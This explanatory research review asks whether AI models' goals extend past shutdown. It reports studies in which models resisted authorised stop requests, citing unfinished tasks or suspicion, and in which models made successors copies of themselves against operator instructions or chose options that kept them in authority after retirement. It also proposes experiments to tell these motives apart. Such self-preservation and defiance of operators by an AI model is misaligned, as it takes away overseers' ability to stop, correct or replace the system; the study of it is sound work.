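In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten models on realistic office and computing tasks in which a shortcut would help. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Blocking the official way of finishing raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This suggests that the models' behavior depended on whether they could finish the task, not on how important the task sounded. But a model is still running when it finishes a task, so the result fits both an objective that counts what happens after shutdown and one that doesn't.

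### What models say about their reasons

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted recorded work sessions with a request to stop, and let models check that the request came from the authorised operator. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models, using two sets of programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2) and a collection of real developers' conversations (SWE-chat). Models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2 (3.6% of tests), followed by SWE-chat (1.4%) and SWE-bench Verified (0.8%). A separate model then classified the reasons the tested models gave.

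| Main stated reasons for not complying | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Agrees to stop, but selects "defer" | 1.8% | 0% | 18.5% |
| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

Concern for the task accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of these responses, if we add the two rows about priority and nearly finished work. In one example, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but asked for a delay because it hadn't submitted a completed fix. Nearly a fifth of the SWE-chat failures look more like confusion about which option to choose.

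Results on the timing of the requests are mixed. A model has less to lose near the end of the job if its objective adds something for every step it works, but it may have more to lose if it wants a finished product, because by then it is more likely to succeed. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% early in the session to 1.2% late in it. On Terminal-Bench it fell towards the end, partly because models found the requests less suspicious, and on SWE-chat it showed no clear trend.

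In all three sets of tests, rates were lowest when the message was that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the model's changes. A model whose goals include what happens to its work would have little reason to continue. But cancellation also withdraws the instruction to do the work, so an obedient model would stop too. In earlier runs without a way to check requests, rates were instead lowest when a human overseer ordered an emergency halt.

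Biyani and colleagues caution that the stated reasons don't establish a model's underlying motivation. *Technical Report* (2025), which examines how agents' goals drift over long runs, found that agents' stated goals generally matched their behaviour. Both departed further from the assigned goal as the runs grew longer. This is some evidence that stated reasons are informative.

Models with quite different goals can cite unfinished work as a reason against being shut down. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) trained models to treat their own continued operation as worth preserving, and the training answers cited unfinished work among the losses from shutdown. A comparison set of answers omitted the model's personal stake but still cited practical losses. A model that cares about its own survival can therefore give the same reason as one that cares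 about the task. So could a model whose objective counts only what happens while it is running, since it would lose the credit for finishing.

### Influencing a successor

Retirement is a more direct test, because a model that helps build its successor can influence what happens after it stops. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) gave models different ideas of what they were, such as a set of weights, a single running instance or a family of models. When a model's idea of itself could also apply to its successor, the model made the successor a continuation of itself about half the time, against the operator's instructions. Most of the time, it also passed its idea of itself on to the successor.

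In one experiment, models with an assigned self-conception chose an option that would keep them in authority after retirement, at rates from 4% to 17%. These choices are hard to explain with an objective that ends when the model stops, so they suggest that models can have goals that extend past retirement. But the base model never chose that option, so the experiment is poor evidence that ordinary models already have such goals.

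These models seem to care about continuing themselves through a successor, which is different from caring whether a task gets done. A model that cared only about the task should accept any successor that would do it equally well. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test of a similar distinction by Migliarini and colleagues (2026), who asked models to judge a software upgrade, first while playing the system in use and then while playing its possible replacement. They inferred a bias towards self-preservation when a model cited the costs of switching in the first role but dismissed them in the second.

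### Varying who finishes the work

A direct test of whether a model's goals end at shutdown would vary whether someone else finishes the task afterwards and hold the instructions fixed. Suppose a model learns that it will shut down with either 2 or 20 maths problems left. In half the runs, another system will solve the remaining problems equally well, and in the other half nobody will. The model's loss from stopping, in solved problems, depends on its objective:

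| Problems left | Does someone else finish? | Loss if any solution counts | Loss if only its own solutions count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | No | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | Yes | 0 | 20 |

If the model's objective counts whether the task gets finished after its shutdown, the model should resist shutdown less when someone else will finish the task. If the objective counts only what happens while the model is running, a successor should make no difference, but the model should resist more when it has more problems left. If the model follows the shutdown instruction, its behaviour should be the same in all four cases. If its objective is to keep running for its own sake, it should resist even when no problems are left.

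The instructions can't be so clear that every model complies, or there will be no resistance to compare. If a model resists in 40% of runs when nobody will finish the task, researchers could detect a fall to 30% with 500 runs in each condition, since the difference would be about three times its standard error.

Changing only the model's expectations about the task would be harder. *Why Did My Model Do That?* recommends careful changes to the prompt or environment as the best way to test a motive, but warns that it is difficult to know what a change has altered. If the operator announces that another system will take over, the model may infer that the operator no longer needs it to finish. An obedient model would then resist shutdown less too. To avoid this, the operator could give identical instructions every time, while a work queue shows whether a second system is free. Researchers could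 check that the model has understood the queue by asking it, in separate runs, how likely the work is to get finished.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues make this kind of comparison. They permit a shortcut in two versions of a task but make it useful in only one, so they can measure the effect of its usefulness without changing the rules.

Some models now resist shutdown so rarely that this test might reveal nothing. In ShutdownMod, GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 each failed to comply with at most 0.3% of requests in any of the three sets. Researchers could instead measure whether these models prepare for shutdown. Just before the shutdown, the model would choose between solving one more problem and writing a handover note, and the queue would show whether anyone was going to read the note. A model with a while-running objective has no reason to write the note in either case. A model that cares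 about the rest of the task should write it more often when someone will read it. Models may write such notes out of habit, so the evidence would be the difference between how often the model writes the note with a reader and without one.

Both tests give the model its goal in a prompt, and a model may not treat goals it acquired in training the same way. Biyani and colleagues suggest testing models deliberately trained to have bad goals. Researchers could also use this approach to check the tests, by training one model to value solved problems whoever solves them and another to value only its own solutions, then seeing whether the tests distinguish them.
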